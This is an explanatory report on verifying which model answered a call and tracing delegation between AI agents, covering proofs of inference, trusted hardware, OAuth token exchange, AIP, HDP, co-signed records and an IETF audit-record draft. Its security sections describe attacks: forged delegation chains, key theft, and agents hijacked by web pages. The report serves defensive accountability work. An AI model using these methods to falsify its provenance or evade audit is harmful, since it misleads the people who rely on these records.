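An investigator usually wants to know which model was behind a particular action. Suppose the booking agency's reseller substitutes a cheaper model in 10% of calls at random, and the agency's agent makes five calls to book the flight. The chance that all five reach the genuine model is 0.9^5, or 59%, so 41% of such bookings involve the substitute at least once. A test over several hundred calls may show that the reseller substitutes models, but it cannot show whether the substitute answered any of the five calls behind the wrong ticket.

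Testing the suspicious reply by itself does not solve this. If 100 of 1,000 replies came from substitutes, a classifier that catches 87% of substitutes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine replies would flag 87 substitutes and 45 genuine replies, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. At the 54% detection rate that Tian found after a handover, almost half would be wrong. With four official replies for comparison and a 5% false-alarm rate, LINEUP can expose at most 25% of substitutes from a single turn, because a genuine reply comes last one time in five.

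Ordinary model output has no marker that identifies the model as reliably as DNA identifies the species in a piece of meat, but the provider could add one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secret watermark in the short summaries that some models give of their reasoning. An auditor assigns each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in its summaries. The provider has to cooperate. The watermark also covers only the summary, so a provider could still write the answer with a different model.

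### Secure hardware

Evidence about an individual call is easier to get from inside the provider's system. One way to get it is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change.

The hardware computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the software it loads, and that software hashes the model's weights. The chip signs these hashes with a key that traces back to one its manufacturer installed. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with published values for the claimed model. The signed statement, called an attestation, must also contain a key for the customer's connection, to show that the answers come from the same machine. Otherwise, a reseller could present a genuine attestation from one machine and answer from another.

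Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slows a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip. It reduced output by 15% with a single request at a time but by less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service runs. The first word took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that software and configuration changes bring protected inference close to the performance of unprotected inference. The slowdown may be larger for a service that often loads different models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work in which swapping models took longer with protection on.

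The customer now has to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the provider. The provider has physical access to the chip, and anyone who extracted its signing key could sign false statements. The software also has to be open to inspection. Otherwise, a correct hash shows only that some unknown program ran, and that program could be forwarding requests elsewhere.

### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof of inference, the customer doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without necessarily revealing them. For each answer, the provider produces a proof that those weights turn the given prompt into the given output. The customer can check the proof without having the weights or running the model again.

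The prover records the calculation as a huge table of numbers, together with equations that a correct table must satisfy, and encodes the table as polynomials. Two different low-degree polynomials have the same value at very few points, so checks at random points will almost certainly expose a false table.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on November 2. The system runs on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times that of ordinary inference. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, so companies with closed models could in principle use the technique.

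*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a rival system and describes some of FlashProve's limits. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely continuation of the text so far. It does not check random word choice, and a reply the provider cut short passes as a complete, shorter one. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped.

Generating a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4,096 tokens, a proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds. Unlike FlashProve, Sable leaks a little information about the weights with each proof. About 20,000 proofs leak enough to reveal a closed model, so Solberg intends Sable for open models.

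Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem but changes the model slightly. On a standard text sample, Sable's version of the Qwen model and the original rank the same next token highest 86.3% of the time, and for FlashProve the figure is above 90%. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve the altered version, because the proof does not apply to answers from the original.

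With exact arithmetic, the same prompt and random seed always give the same reply. A provider could therefore store the prompt and seed and produce a proof only if someone disputed the reply. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as a reply, proving one reply in 100 would add about 50% to the provider's total computation.

### Checking part of the work

Faster methods check only some of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run. The verifier then picks paths through the network and checks the values and weights that the provider reveals along them. For a small Llama model, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4. zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole calculation, takes 388 seconds to make a proof for the same model.

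Sampling may miss a small change. If 1% of the possible checks would fail, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of including at least one that fails. Swapping the entire model is harder to hide, since the replacement's values would differ from the committed weights almost everywhere.

TOPLOC, which Solberg also describes, hashes features of the model's intermediate values. The auditor reruns the claimed model and checks whether the values are close enough, allowing for rounding. The method adds little work for the provider, but the auditor needs the weights and has to decide how much difference to accept.

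*Maverick* (2026), a system unrelated to Meta's model of that name, has the customer's computer check the server's work as it arrives. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, and there is an old shortcut for checking such a product. Suppose the table has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input is (5, 6). The correct output is (17, 39). Beforehand, the customer picks secret multipliers, say 2 and 3, and combines the rows into one: 2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (11, 16). When the output arrives, the customer compares two sums:

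- From the input: 11 × 5 + 16 × 6 = 151
- From the output: 2 × 17 + 3 × 39 = 151

If the server had returned (18, 39), the second sum would have been 153. A server that does not know the multipliers is very unlikely to find a wrong answer that passes. With real models, the customer needs only one short combined row for each table, not the whole table. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes, the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes.

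The server does no work beyond running the model. FlashProve, by contrast, takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single token of the same model and about 21 seconds to check the proof, according to the *Maverick* paper. But a customer who knows the secret multipliers could invent a wrong output that passes the check, so a pass would convince the customer without giving a court or an insurer much evidence. A Sable or FlashProve proof can convince anyone who checks it.

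All of these methods tie an answer to a set of weights, but someone still has to connect the weights to a name. Anyone can do this for an open model by downloading the weights and calculating the hash. Customers of a closed model have to accept the company's statement that a hash belongs to, for example, Fable, though they could at least tell if the weights changed from one day to the next. A valid proof that Composer 2 wrote an answer would not have revealed that it was built on Kimi.

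## Signed delegation chains

Proof that a particular model wrote a booking request does not show who allowed the agent to send it. Often the company that receives the request cannot tell that an agent was involved, because the agent has logged in as its user. In the flight example, if the traveler gave her agent her booking agency password, the agency's log would record the request as hers.

South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, notes that services often log an agent's call exactly as they log the user's own. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. About 31% said their organizations let agents run under human identities, 43% said they used accounts shared by several programs, and 68% said they could not clearly tell an agent's activity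 from a person's. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures may overstate the problem.

### Token exchange

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use someone's account without the password. An authorization server issues the program an access token, a temporary credential that the program presents to the service it is accessing. OAuth's designers had a single program in mind, so if the traveler's agent passes its token to the agency's agent, the airline cannot tell which of the two is using it.

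*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade the token it received for a new one before it calls the next service. The new token can allow either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, it identifies only the user, so the recipient cannot tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, a subject claim, `sub`, identifies the user whose authority the agent is using, and an actor claim, `act`, identifies the agent.

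After the first hop, the traveler's agent would hold a token like this one, which it shows to the agency (expiry times omitted):

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://agency.example",
  "sub": "traveler@mail.example",
  "scope": "flights:search flights:book",
  "act": {"sub": "travelers-agent"}
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the authorization server, and the audience, `aud`, is the company that should accept the token. The agency's agent sends this token and its own credential to the authorization server. It gets back a new token for the airline, with the earlier actor inside the current one:

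```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://airline.example",
  "sub": "traveler@mail.example",
  "scope": "flights:book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agency-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "travelers-agent"}
  }
}
```

The airline's agent makes one more exchange before it calls the reservation system:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://reservations.airline.example",
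  "sub": "traveler@mail.example",
  "scope": "flights:book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "airline-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agency-agent",
      "act": {"sub": "travelers-agent"}
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is still the traveler, and the actors run backwards from the airline's agent to hers.

Under the standard, the reservation system may consider only the top-level claims and the current actor, the airline's agent, when deciding whether to allow the purchase. Earlier actors in the list are "informational only". An airline that wanted to refuse every booking that had passed through an outside agent, as United now does, would therefore violate the standard if it based the refusal on the nested names.

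This caution makes sense because each exchange produces a new token that only the latest authorization server has signed. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposed extension, points out that the recipient has to trust that server to have copied the earlier names accurately.

The scope in these tokens narrows from searching and booking to booking alone, but only because the agency's agent asked for less. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that a program can request and receive wider permissions than an earlier agent in the chain had. The new token also has no lasting connection to the old one, so if the traveler withdrew her agent's permission, the tokens already issued to the agency and the airline might keep working.

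The example assumes that all three companies accept tokens from one authorization server. If each company has its own server, the agency's agent first exchanges its token for a signed grant at the agency's server, then presents that grant to the airline's server, which issues a new token. The IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026) standardizes this procedure and was open for final comments until May 11.

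### A valid token for a false chain

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a paper Chhaya sent to the IETF's OAuth group in February 2026, describes how an agent could obtain a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened. An attacker who controls the traveler's agent and has copied a hotel agent's credential from a shared log could send that credential and the traveler's token to the authorization server, as if the traveler's agent were delegating to the hotel's. The server checks that each is genuine, but the standard does not require it to check that they belong to the same task. It issues a token in which the hotel agent is acting for the traveler. An investigator would then blame the hotel for what the attacker did next.

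Chhaya anticipated the objection that nested actors are only informational. He answers that companies use these lists in audits, so a false one can shift the blame even if it never affects access. He is right as far as tracing is concerned. The objection also does not apply to this example, because the false name is the current actor, which recipients may rely on. His case is weaker when the hotel agent hands over its credential willingly, since the two agents have then arguably made the delegation that the token records.

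The standard already contains a partial remedy. A token can carry a `may_act` claim listing who may act for the subject, and the server can reject anyone else. This does not help if the attacker controls an agent on the list.

Chhaya also suggests a signed receipt for each step, which *OAuth Actor Receipts* would provide. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats for the chain, some of which let companies disclose only part of it.

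### AIP: permissions that can only shrink

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which puts the whole chain into one token that each agent extends. The user's system signs the first block, which sets the permitted actions, a spending limit, a maximum number of delegations and an expiry time. An agent that delegates adds a block naming the next agent, its permissions and the purpose of the handover, and signs the block with its own key. If a block allows more than the one before it, the token fails verification.

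For the flight, a simplified token might contain:

```
Block 0  Authority, signed by the traveler's system
         allowed: search, book    budget: $400    max_depth: 3
Block 1  Delegation to the agency's agent, signed by her agent
         allowed: search, book    budget: $350
         context: "find and book a cheap flight"
Block 2  Delegation to the airline's agent, signed by the agency's agent
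         allowed: book            budget: $350
         context: "book a seat on the morning flight"
Block 3  Completion, signed by the airline's agent
         status: completed    result_hash: 7d1f...    cost: $1,900
```

The agency's agent has left out the word "cheap", but the airline can still read it in Block 1, along with the $350 limit. That would strengthen the traveler's claim for a refund. It might not have stopped the purchase, because AIP checks that limits never rise from block to block, while the software running the agents has to track what they spend.

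Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a token with five delegations takes less than a millisecond. In ten test runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to tasks that took about 2.7 seconds. Prakash ran all the tests on a single machine.

AIP also rejected all 600 simulated attacks, which were of six kinds. Ordinary signed tokens stopped only four of those kinds, missing attacks that delegated too many times or left the purpose blank. Both break rules that AIP itself introduces, so ordinary tokens could hardly have caught them. An agent can also satisfy the purpose rule by writing anything in the field.

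The completion block is optional, and by default it contains only the agent's own claim about its work. The delegating agent or an outside auditor can add a second signature after checking the result, but AIP does not require this.

AIP also has no working system for cancelling a token and relies on tokens expiring within an hour. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a design in which the recipient checks at every hop whether anyone has withdrawn the permission. This check is harder when agents can extend tokens offline, and South calls the problem largely unsolved.

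### HDP: keeping the original instruction

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) puts more weight on the person's original request. Its token contains the person's identity, a session number, a plain-language statement of intent and optional lists of permitted tools. The system that creates the token for the user, called the issuer, signs all of this. No later agent can change "book a cheap flight" without invalidating the signature, so the airline could compare the traveler's own words with the request it received.

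Each agent then adds a numbered hop with its name, the time and a summary of what it is doing. The signature on a hop covers the issuer's signature and every earlier hop, so anyone who removed the agency from the middle of the chain would invalidate the hops after it. A recipient runs seven checks:

1. The protocol version is one it supports.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The issuer's signature is valid.
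4. The hop numbers have no gaps or duplicates.
5. Every hop's signature is valid.
6. The chain is within the permitted length.
7. The session number matches the current session.

None of these needs a network connection, and the *HDP* paper puts the time for a ten-hop chain at under two milliseconds.

Version 0.1 has a serious weakness for tracing because the issuer's key signs every hop. A valid signature on the agency's hop shows only that the issuer recorded it. The company hosting the traveler's agent could invent the hop without the agency's agent taking part. According to the paper, version 0.2 will give each agent its own key.

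HDP also records the permission but doesn't enforce it. The airline's software has to check whether a business-class ticket fits the intent, and an agent that writes a misleading summary of its actions still gets a valid signature. Companies can protect the person's privacy by removing her identity before passing a token on, but then the issuer's signature no longer verifies.

### Signing what each agent sent

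To find out who made the mistake, the traveler needs an independent record of the messages between agents, and neither protocol provides one. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes that each operator sign whatever its agents send. The operator's runtime, the software that hosts the agent, calculates a hash of each output before sending it and signs a record containing the hash, the operator's name, the agent instance, an expiry time, the agent's place in the chain and a random number used only once.

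The agent does not hold the signing key or fill in the record. If a malicious web page takes control of the agency's agent, the agent may send a harmful message, but it cannot make the runtime sign a record of a different message.

Anyone with the message and the record can recalculate the hash and confirm that the signing operator released exactly those bytes. Suppose the traveler's operator signed a request for a cheap flight, but the traveler was booked in business class. If the agency signed a request to the airline for business class, the agency's agent made the mistake. If the agency signed a request for the lowest economy fare, the airline's agent did. The hash does not contain the text, so the companies also have to keep the messages.

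### Linking a record to its parent

If each record is only signed separately, someone could delete the agency's record and the other two would still pass verification. Each record therefore needs a link to its parent, the record of the agent that delegated the task. The record of the agent that received the task is the child. Liu and Yu compare three ways of making the link.

A signed linked list works like a hash-chained log. The child record includes a hash of the parent record, and the child's operator signs the result.

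A Merkle chain replaces the parent's hash with one value computed from all the earlier records. The computer hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. Anyone with that value can then check that a record belongs to a set of eight using only three other hashes. The method adds little for an investigator who already has the whole chain.

Liu and Yu call their third design a co-signed DAG, or directed acyclic graph, which means a network of one-way links with no loops. When a task passes from one operator to another, both sign the same statement:

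τ = (label, hash of parent record, child record without its signatures)

The label identifies the kind of statement, so that nobody can reuse the signatures for another purpose. A handover between two agents of the same operator needs only that operator's signature.

In all three designs, each record also includes its depth in the chain. If the airline presents three records but the last one lists a depth of four, the chain fails verification.

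### What a thief can do with the child's key

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a package for software developers, stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. They searched for the credentials using AI tools already installed on the machines.

Suppose a thief gets the agency's signing key and wants it to look as if the traveler's agent had ordered the business-class ticket. With a signed linked list, this takes three steps:

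1. The thief finds any record that the traveler's operator has signed.
2. The thief calculates its hash, which requires no secret.
3. The thief writes a new agency record containing that hash and signs it with the stolen key.

The hash matches and the signature is valid, so the airline accepts the chain. The traveler's operator never approved the handover, but the format did not require it to. With a Merkle chain, the thief calculates the summary value instead and gets the same result.

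Under the co-signed design, the thief also needs the traveler's operator to sign τ. A signature from an earlier, genuine booking will not work, because τ includes the output hash and random number of the new record. The thief would have to forge a signature or find two records with the same hash, and no practical method is known for either. Liu and Yu's other cases show where the extra signature stops helping:

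| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list or Merkle chain | Co-signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's operator | Claim a parent that never delegated the task | Works | Fails |
| Parent's operator | Change the parent record after a child has linked to it | Fails | Fails |
| One operator running the last several agents | Rewrite that whole end of the chain | Works | Works |
| Both operators | Invent a handover between them | Works | Works |

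The extra signature requires the parent's operator to be online, and the delegation fails if the operator refuses to sign or takes too long.

The parent also cannot sign until the child has produced its output, because τ includes a hash of that output. In Liu and Yu's live test, the child agent had already called a tool by then. An airline's agent that worked in the same order could buy the ticket before anyone asked the agency to co-sign. The missing signature would be evidence against the airline, but the purchase would already have gone through.

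### Measured cost

Checking the links in chains of depth five on a laptop took an average of 24 microseconds per hop for the linked list, 73 for the Merkle chain and 499 for the co-signed design. These times exclude checking each record's own signature.

In the live test, Liu and Yu ran three separate processes on the laptop to stand in for different operators. A parent agent delegated a task to a child, which called a tool and wrote its answer with a Llama model. Across 30 tasks, the average time was 813 milliseconds with co-signing, 5.5% more than the 771 milliseconds without any records. The linked list averaged 826 milliseconds although it involves less work than co-signing, so random variation probably explains part of these gaps. Timed separately, creating the child's record took 11.6 milliseconds and checking everything took 16.7, compared with 681 for the model to write its answer.

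In a cloud test on three Amazon servers in different data-center zones, all 1,000 valid chains passed. Creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0. The system rejected a reused record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key. These figures don't include encrypted connections, the services companies use to guard their keys, or the model.

Liu and Yu also tampered with chains 27,000 times, and their checking program rejected every altered version. As they acknowledge, this mainly tests whether they wrote the program correctly. They controlled every machine in every test, so the results do not show how long a co-signature would take between two unrelated companies.

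### Limits of signatures

If the agency and the airline collude, they can sign a false handover between themselves. They could replace the agency's request for an economy seat with one for business class, and every check would pass. They could not forge the signature of the traveler's operator on her original request, so she could still prove what her agent asked for. She would lose that protection if one company ran both her agent and the agency's.

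Tracing also depends on who can register a key. Liu and Yu assume a list of approved operators, because a criminal who can register freely looks the same as a legitimate company. Much agent software has instead let anyone register. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, adopted a method that lets any program register itself. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or company. AIP allows something similar for short-lived sub-agents, which use their public key as their name. However, the agent that creates a sub-agent must sign a block naming that key, so an investigator can at least trace the sub-agent to its creator.

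A company that does not take part breaks the chain for everyone after it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal proof that one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent downstream. If the agency signs nothing, the airline can refuse the request or start a new chain with the agency as its origin. The new chain would pass every check but lead back only to the agency. DataRobot's *Delegation chains, the confused deputy, and the protocols you actually deploy* describes the same shortcut with OAuth, in which an agent issues itself a new token instead of exchanging the old one, and the new token no longer names the user.

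Partial adoption of co-signing therefore helps less than it might seem to. If half of all operators supported it, and operators dealt with one another at random, both sides could sign only a quarter of handovers between companies.

In an article for O'Reilly, Prakash acknowledges that no approach to signed delegation has reached mainstream use. Prakash also cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found no authentication on any of them. *A2ABreak* (2026) analyzes the security of A2A, a common protocol for messages between agents, and finds that the protocol does not pass the original user's identity or the chain of delegation to later agents.

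Even a complete, fully signed chain may not identify the model. Token exchange identifies users and actors, HDP identifies agents, and Liu and Yu's records identify operators and agent instances. The fields Prakash lists for AIP do not include the model either. South suggests adding the model's name, provider and version to an agent's identity token, but without a hardware attestation or a proof of inference, the operator would usually be signing a claim it had not checked. If the agency's software recorded the requested model instead of the served one, it could sign "Fable 5" for an answer that Opus generated, and the signature would prevent anyone from correcting the name later.

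## The proposed internet standard for agent audit records

Settling the traveler's complaint requires combining records from several companies, which is hard if each company logs in its own format with its own reference numbers. Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposed architecture would give those records a common structure and a shared identifier. The September 2026 version is mostly a plan for standards that still have to be written. Its field names are placeholders, and it describes no working implementation and includes no measurements of overhead.

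### Who records what

The proposal divides record-keeping among the participants, with no central observer watching the whole chain. The traveler's software records what she asked for and approved. Each agent records what it did and what it passed on, and each service records the requests it received. Kühlewind and Birkholz chose this arrangement to limit how much an auditor has to trust any one party. It also suits the flight example, where no single company sees every step.

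A trace identifier links the records. The first system creates this code, and every later system passes it on with its own requests, either in the headers of a web request or inside an access token. Each record also contains the identifier of its parent, the event that led to it. An auditor can use the trace identifier to gather the records and the parent identifiers to put them in order.

Companies already use trace identifiers to find faults in their own systems. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, the network engineer Brian Trammell said that this works in closed environments but not in open ones, according to the IETF's (2026) minutes. A company can order all its teams to pass the identifier on, but an airline cannot give that order to a booking agency. If the agency's agent starts a new trace when it contacts the airline, the airline's records will not link to the traveler's.

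### The flight in four types of record

The draft defines four types of record:

- **Interaction records** contain prompts, answers, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents.
- **Delegation records** show which agent gave authority to which other agent, for what, and with what limits.
- **Authorization transition records** show each change in what an agent may do, such as a new approval or a withdrawn permission. Read in order, they show what was allowed at any moment.
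- **Action records** describe calls to tools and services at the point where they took effect.

Suppose the traveler at first lets her agent only search for flights, then approves a booking, and the agency's agent turns her request for a cheap flight into one for business class. The records could look like this:

| Record | Parent | Type | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | none | Interaction | Traveler to her agent: "Find me a cheap flight to Denver on Friday" |
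| int-2 | int-1 | Interaction | Traveler to her agent: "Yes, book one" |
| auth-1 | int-2 | Authorization transition | Her agent's permission changes from searching to searching and booking |
| del-1 | int-2 | Delegation | Her agent allows the agency's agent to search and book until 6 p.m. |
| int-3 | del-1 | Interaction | Her agent to the agency's: "Book a cheap flight to Denver on Friday" |
| del-2 | int-3 | Delegation | The agency's agent allows the airline's agent to book until 6 p.m. |
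| int-4 | del-2 | Interaction | The agency's agent to the airline's: "Book a business-class seat to Denver on Friday" |
| act-1 | int-4 | Action | The airline's agent creates a booking in the reservation system |

With the fields from the draft's own sample, the action record would be:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-1",
  "trace_id": "trip-7",
  "parent_id": "int-4",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:06:00Z",
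  "type": "action",
  "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "airline-agent"},
  "on_behalf_of": {"type": "user", "id": "traveler-123"},
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "reservations.airline.example",
    "operation": "create_booking"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["traveler-123", "travelers-agent",
                       "agency-agent", "airline-agent"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["flights:book"],
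    "expires_at": "2026-12-01T18:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

An auditor could find the fault in four steps:

1. Collect every record with the trace identifier `trip-7`.
2. Start at the booking, act-1, and follow the parents back to the traveler's request, int-1.
3. Check that each agent had permission for what it did.
4. Compare each message with the one before it, and look for the first change in meaning.

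The permission check passes because all three agents were allowed to book. Comparing the messages shows that int-3 was a request for a cheap flight and int-4 was a request for business class, so the agency's agent departed from the original request. Software can do most of the matching, but someone may have to judge whether a message has changed in meaning. If the agency's agent had asked for "a flexible economy fare", it would be less clear whether that counted as cheap.

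The result depends entirely on the messages between the agents. The draft's sample delegation record has a scope and an expiry time but no description of the task. Its sample action record names the operation but not the details, so act-1 does not show which class of seat the agent booked. Without int-3 and int-4, the trace would show a properly authorized booking. Kühlewind and Birkholz give no sample interaction record and suggest using a format from a separate proposal.

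They are also unclear about who writes an action record. Their overview says the agent does, and that services write a separate "service record", which is not one of the four types. Elsewhere, the action record comes from the system where the call took effect, which for the flight would be the reservation system. An investigator would prefer the reservation system's record, because the airline's agent is one of the agents under investigation.

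### Attestation and the transparency log

The agency might answer the complaint with its own copy of int-3, which does not contain the word "cheap". Its logging software may have recorded the message wrongly, or an employee may have edited the record after the complaint.

Attestation helps with faulty or dishonest logging software by tying a record to evidence about which software was running and how the operator had configured it. If the agency had modified its logger to shorten incoming messages, a verifier could see that the program differed from the approved version. A record can also indicate that evidence about the machine is missing.

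The transparency log helps detect later edits to a record. The agency registers its record and gets a receipt, which will not match a different version produced later. The log also has to show every auditor the same history, so the agency cannot give the traveler one version and a regulator another.

This protection starts only at registration, so the agency could alter a record before then. Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered before they leave the company's systems, or as soon as the network allows. An attacker might also take over the verifier or the log, so they suggest using several of each where that risk matters. Attestation and logging are both optional.

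In a simpler arrangement, agents exchange records over the connection they already have. The company hosting the traveler's agent would then receive the agency's copy of int-3 during the booking, before anyone had a reason to change it. This requires no outside log, but each company stores its own evidence, and a company that ran both agents would hold both copies.

### The missing model name

The action record, act-1, identifies the airline's agent and the traveler, but not the model. None of the draft's sample records has a field for the model requested or the model served. If the airline had moved its agent to a cheaper model the day before, act-1 would look the same.

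Attestation could help identify which model acted if an airline runs the model on its own machines. If the airline calls a provider's model over the internet, evidence about the airline's machines covers only the agent software. The provider fits the draft's definition of a service, a remote system that others reach over a network, so it could in principle write its own record of each call, but that record would also need a model field.

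OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, already has suitable fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* defines one field for the model that a program requests, `gen_ai.request.model`, and another for "the name of the model that generated the response", `gen_ai.response.model`. When Fable's safeguards pass a request to Opus, the two fields would be `claude-fable-5` and `claude-opus-4-8`. A company could find such switches by searching for records in which the names differ. Some differences would be harmless, since a provider may report the full version name, "gpt-4-0613", when a program requests "gpt-4".

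The response field is recommended but not required. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also recommends titling each record with the operation and the requested model. An engineer scanning the titles would therefore see Fable's name on an answer that Opus wrote.

The program that called the model writes this record, but it cannot see which model ran, so it normally has to copy the name from the response. The field is therefore only as reliable as the provider or reseller that supplied the name, and a dishonest reseller can make the two fields match.

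A record can name the wrong provider even when no one has falsified it. Many companies accept calls in OpenAI's format, so software may record OpenAI as the provider of another company's model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* asks software to fill in the provider's name to its "best knowledge" and warns that the actual provider may differ.

The calling program has the web address it sent the request to, and OpenTelemetry records this address as `server.address`. The field would have exposed the unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues found in research code, but not which models those resellers served.

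*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), the request for an IETF session on the subject, lists OpenTelemetry as software that might implement the work. If the audit records adopted OpenTelemetry's model fields, each model call would need its own record under the same trace identifier, because an action can follow from several calls. The airline's agent might use one call to read the agency's message and another to choose the fare code, and a fallback could affect either. A single pair of model names on the action record would not show which model chose the fare.

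### Services that keep no records

Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design cannot force a service to record what happened, fails if the operators in every role collude, and does not make the model behind an agent behave well. They designed it to support investigations after the fact, not to stop a bad purchase in progress.

If the reservation system keeps no record, the only account of the final request comes from the airline's agent. The ticket proves that a purchase took place, but not whether the agent asked for business class or the reservation system misread a request for economy.

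Some services would be unable to take part. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer building software for delegating logins to agents, replied to the proposal in May that an agent shopping for a consumer will meet sites with no OAuth server. Such a site may recognize a customer only by a session cookie, a code the browser sends with each request, so it has no token from which to read the delegation chain.

Sweeney asked for a receipt tied to the content of each request, whether or not the site uses OAuth, and for guidance on delegation chains that mix login methods. He has a commercial interest in the answer, but a consumer's agent must use whatever login a shop offers. The September draft still bases delegation on OAuth.

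### Privacy

Companies can join the records using the same identifiers that auditors use. Flanagan worries that services could link a person's activities, much as advertisers track people across websites. For example, a service might learn that the same person used agents to look for affordable housing, manage an illness and work out whether they can afford to retire.

Two identifiers in the sample records could link a traveler's activities. The trace identifier covers one task, so it could link the airline, hotel and clinic in a single medical trip. The user identifier, `traveler-123`, could link every task she gives to any agent for as long as she keeps it. The records also show which agents took part earlier and roughly how large the task was. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that companies already use similar tracing data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it for reconnaissance.

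They suggest several remedies, each of which hides something different:

| Measure | What it hides | What remains, or what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Register only a hash of each message | The text, from people who can read the log | The log still shows that an interaction took place and when |
| Encrypt the trace identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it | The link between services | The services cannot follow the chain themselves |
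| Use a different identifier for each service | The fact that two services dealt with the same person | An auditor needs a list that matches the identifiers |
| Replace the earlier part of the chain with a code at a company's boundary | The people and agents involved before that point | Only the company that issued the code can interpret it |

A hash gives less protection to short, predictable messages. Anyone who suspects that a message read "Book a cheap flight to Denver on Friday" can hash that sentence and compare the two hashes. Adding a secret random number to the message before hashing it prevents this.

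Replacing part of the chain with a code makes tracing hardest. The airline would learn only that the request came through the agency. An auditor could find the traveler's agent only if the agency had kept the list of codes and handed it over, and the agency may be the company at fault. Separate identifiers are less of a problem if the company hosting the traveler's agent keeps the matching list, since that company already knows who she is and what she asked for.

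Flanagan also questions how much each service needs to know. A service can often check that an agent has permission without learning who granted it. An airline needs a passenger's name to issue a ticket, but a site that only compares fares does not.

### Progress toward a standard

The draft has no official standing. Two individuals wrote it, and it expires on March 11, 2027 unless they update it. The IETF normally turns such proposals into standards through working groups, and none has adopted this one.

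In May 2026, Kühlewind requested a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether to form a working group. Thomas Fossati quickly objected, in the IETF exchange *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, that the proposal seemed to overlap with several existing groups. The request partly supports his objection, since the only entirely new element it lists is the data model for the records, and the rest adapts or extends existing standards. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that a new group is needed because none of those standards connects a user's intent to the final action across companies. The IETF declined the request on July 6 without giving a reason in the request's public history.

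At a related session later that month on communication between agents, participants favored forming a working group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38, in non-binding shows of hands. According to the IETF's minutes, Naveed Ihsanullah argued that audit records are worth building only if they identify who was responsible for an agent, and that the credentials an agent uses while running do not name a lasting owner.

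The audit session took place in November at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. The agenda allowed 90 minutes and ruled out presentations of particular technical solutions. Speakers were to present three uses, covering consumers, companies setting up cloud services, and audits of audio and text. Half an hour of open discussion about the group's scope and charter followed. Flanagan's account of the meeting, published on December 1, mentions the session but does not report a decision on whether to form a group.

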